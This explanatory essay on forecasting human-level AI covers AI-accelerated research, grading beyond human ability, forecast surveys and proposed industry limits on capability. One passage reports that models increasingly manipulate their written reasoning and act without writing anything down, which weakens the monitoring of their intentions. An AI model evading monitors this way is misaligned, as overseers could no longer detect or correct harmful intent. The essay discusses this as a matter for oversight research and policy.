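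Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, but METR's earlier review found that a staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people judge such effects badly. Lines of code are no better as a measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

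Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same model gives a reason for doubt. If researchers went from working 10 times as fast to 100 times, with no extra experiments, overall progress would rise from about 2 times the old rate to about 5.5, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Whether experiments are really such a bottleneck is just what outsiders would like to know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

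Narayanan is more sceptical. He notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so benchmark scores can't show whether he is right.

If AI has doubled the pace, it did so before it could replace a good AI researcher. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Human level still matters, but at the end of the process. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a new model in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then the work goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes 100 times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit the pace, although computing power still does.

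The last few tasks that need a person therefore matter far more than their share of the work suggests. Narayanan welcomes the delay they cause, because people who are still part of the process can oversee it. He would rather regulate a research process that runs without people than try to define a threshold for superintelligence.

### When people can't grade the answers

People also write the tests for AI and decide which answers count as right. This still works for a while after AI surpasses human ability, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game of chess, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician would have found. But nobody can quickly tell whether a ten-year plan for a company is better than the one its directors would have written.

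Once a model knows more than the graders, its score can mislead them. For example, the experts who wrote a 100-question test might share a misconception that makes their answer key wrong on the ten hardest questions. A model with the same misconception would score 100, and a model that got everything right would score 90. The graders can correct the key by investigating the disagreements, but only while they can follow the better model's reasoning.

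Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects measurement to get harder still as AI surpasses people in more ways.

Pachocki is especially worried about monitoring. OpenAI's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI checks that text for signs of bad intentions. He says the company can rely on these checks less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and the newest ones can do more without writing anything down. A model could therefore become impossible to monitor while still worse than people at some kinds of work, or remain easy to monitor long after it had passed them.

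### How the milestone moves the date

Forecasts of human-level AI can differ by decades because of how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated this for every *occupation*. The table shows their answers alongside those the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 and published that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

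| Who answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |

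The 69-year gap between the first two rows is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Perhaps respondents pictured the whole job of a surgeon or teacher when they read "occupation", and something small when they read "task". Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap. The 2023 forecasts are now out of date, but they still show how much the wording of a definition can change the answers.

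The dates 2047 and 2050 refer to different milestones, so their closeness does not mean the forecasts agree. The 2026 milestone excludes jobs that are mainly physical, which makes it easier to reach, but it requires AI to outperform most professionals in every other occupation. The 2050 date also assumes that the milestone is reached this century. An expert who thinks there is a 70% chance of that, and an even chance by 2050 if so, gives only a 35% chance of reaching it by 2050. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, so its members might give earlier dates now.

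None of these milestones is a good guide to when AI research starts to speed up, which METR thinks has already happened. A government that prepared only for a speedup starting in 2050 would be decades late.

### Limits "relative to people"

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the technology journalist Constantin (2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring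 progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had also left the first limit open a week earlier. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the new proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that kept the promise would have to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards worked. But until someone sets a numerical limit and appoints an inspector, each company can decide for itself whether it has kept the promise.

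In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers at a conference in October suggested limiting how intelligent AI may become. Newton points out that a strict limit would amount to a ban on superhuman AI, that much depends on how intelligence is defined, and that nobody can yet enforce such a limit.

A limit on perplexity would also miss some improvements in AI. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but objected that perplexity doesn't capture anything models learn after pretraining. If the leading companies' models are like the open ones that Ivanov studied, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and AI would keep getting further ahead of people while its official perplexity score stayed the same.

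*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. This is a good argument against the phrase "model IQ", but it doesn't rule out a limit based on perplexity. A speed limit works without a theory of what makes driving dangerous, because speed is easy to measure and faster crashes do more harm. A perplexity limit could work too, if perplexity tracked danger well enough and companies couldn't game it too easily.

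However, we can't use perplexity to measure how far AI is above people. In tests of text prediction, people did worse than a small and already outdated model, so by this measure AI passed them years ago. A limit of, say, 0.70 would be relative to earlier AI models, not to people.

For a single ability, "relative to people" can have a clear meaning. For example, a rule could forbid chess programs rated more than 400 points above the best human. For finding flaws in software, a rule could compare an AI with the best human team, given the same programs and the same amount of time. But without an agreed scale, regulators couldn't combine these margins into one overall distance, so they would need a separate limit for each ability that worried them.

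A limit based on human ability also needs to specify whether the humans have AI tools. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as human abilities grow, but better AI tools also increase those abilities. If people with AI tools set the standard, every improvement in the tools raises the limit, which might then never constrain AI. People without such tools would be a steadier standard, but they may be a poor guide to how much AI a society can handle.

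Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it doesn't require ranking minds. Testers could hide harmful actions in a model's work and count how many the monitors catch.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants legislation to include a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The limit wouldn't require a ranking either, because it would restrict how AI develops, whatever level it has reached.

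### What to forecast instead

"Human level" refers to several thresholds at different levels of ability. An employer can replace some workers with an AI that is worse than they are at the job, if it is cheap and its mistakes are easy to catch. AI can speed up research before it can do a researcher's whole job. The point at which people can no longer check an AI's work depends on the kind of work. As Schneider warned, someone who waits for a humanlike machine could miss all of these thresholds.

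A forecaster should therefore specify which people the AI is compared with, the tasks, the cost, the error rate and the amount of human help, and say whether the date is when something becomes possible or when it becomes common. "Human-level AI by 2035" leaves all of this out. A better forecast would give the probability that, by the end of 2030, an AI working alone will settle 95% of an insurer's claims for less than the insurer pays its staff to do so, with an error rate no higher than its median claims handler's. A forecast about AI research could give the date when a company first trains a better model without any person choosing the experiments. A forecast about human judgement could give the date when experts with a week to check an AI's work find fewer than half of the errors testers planted in it.
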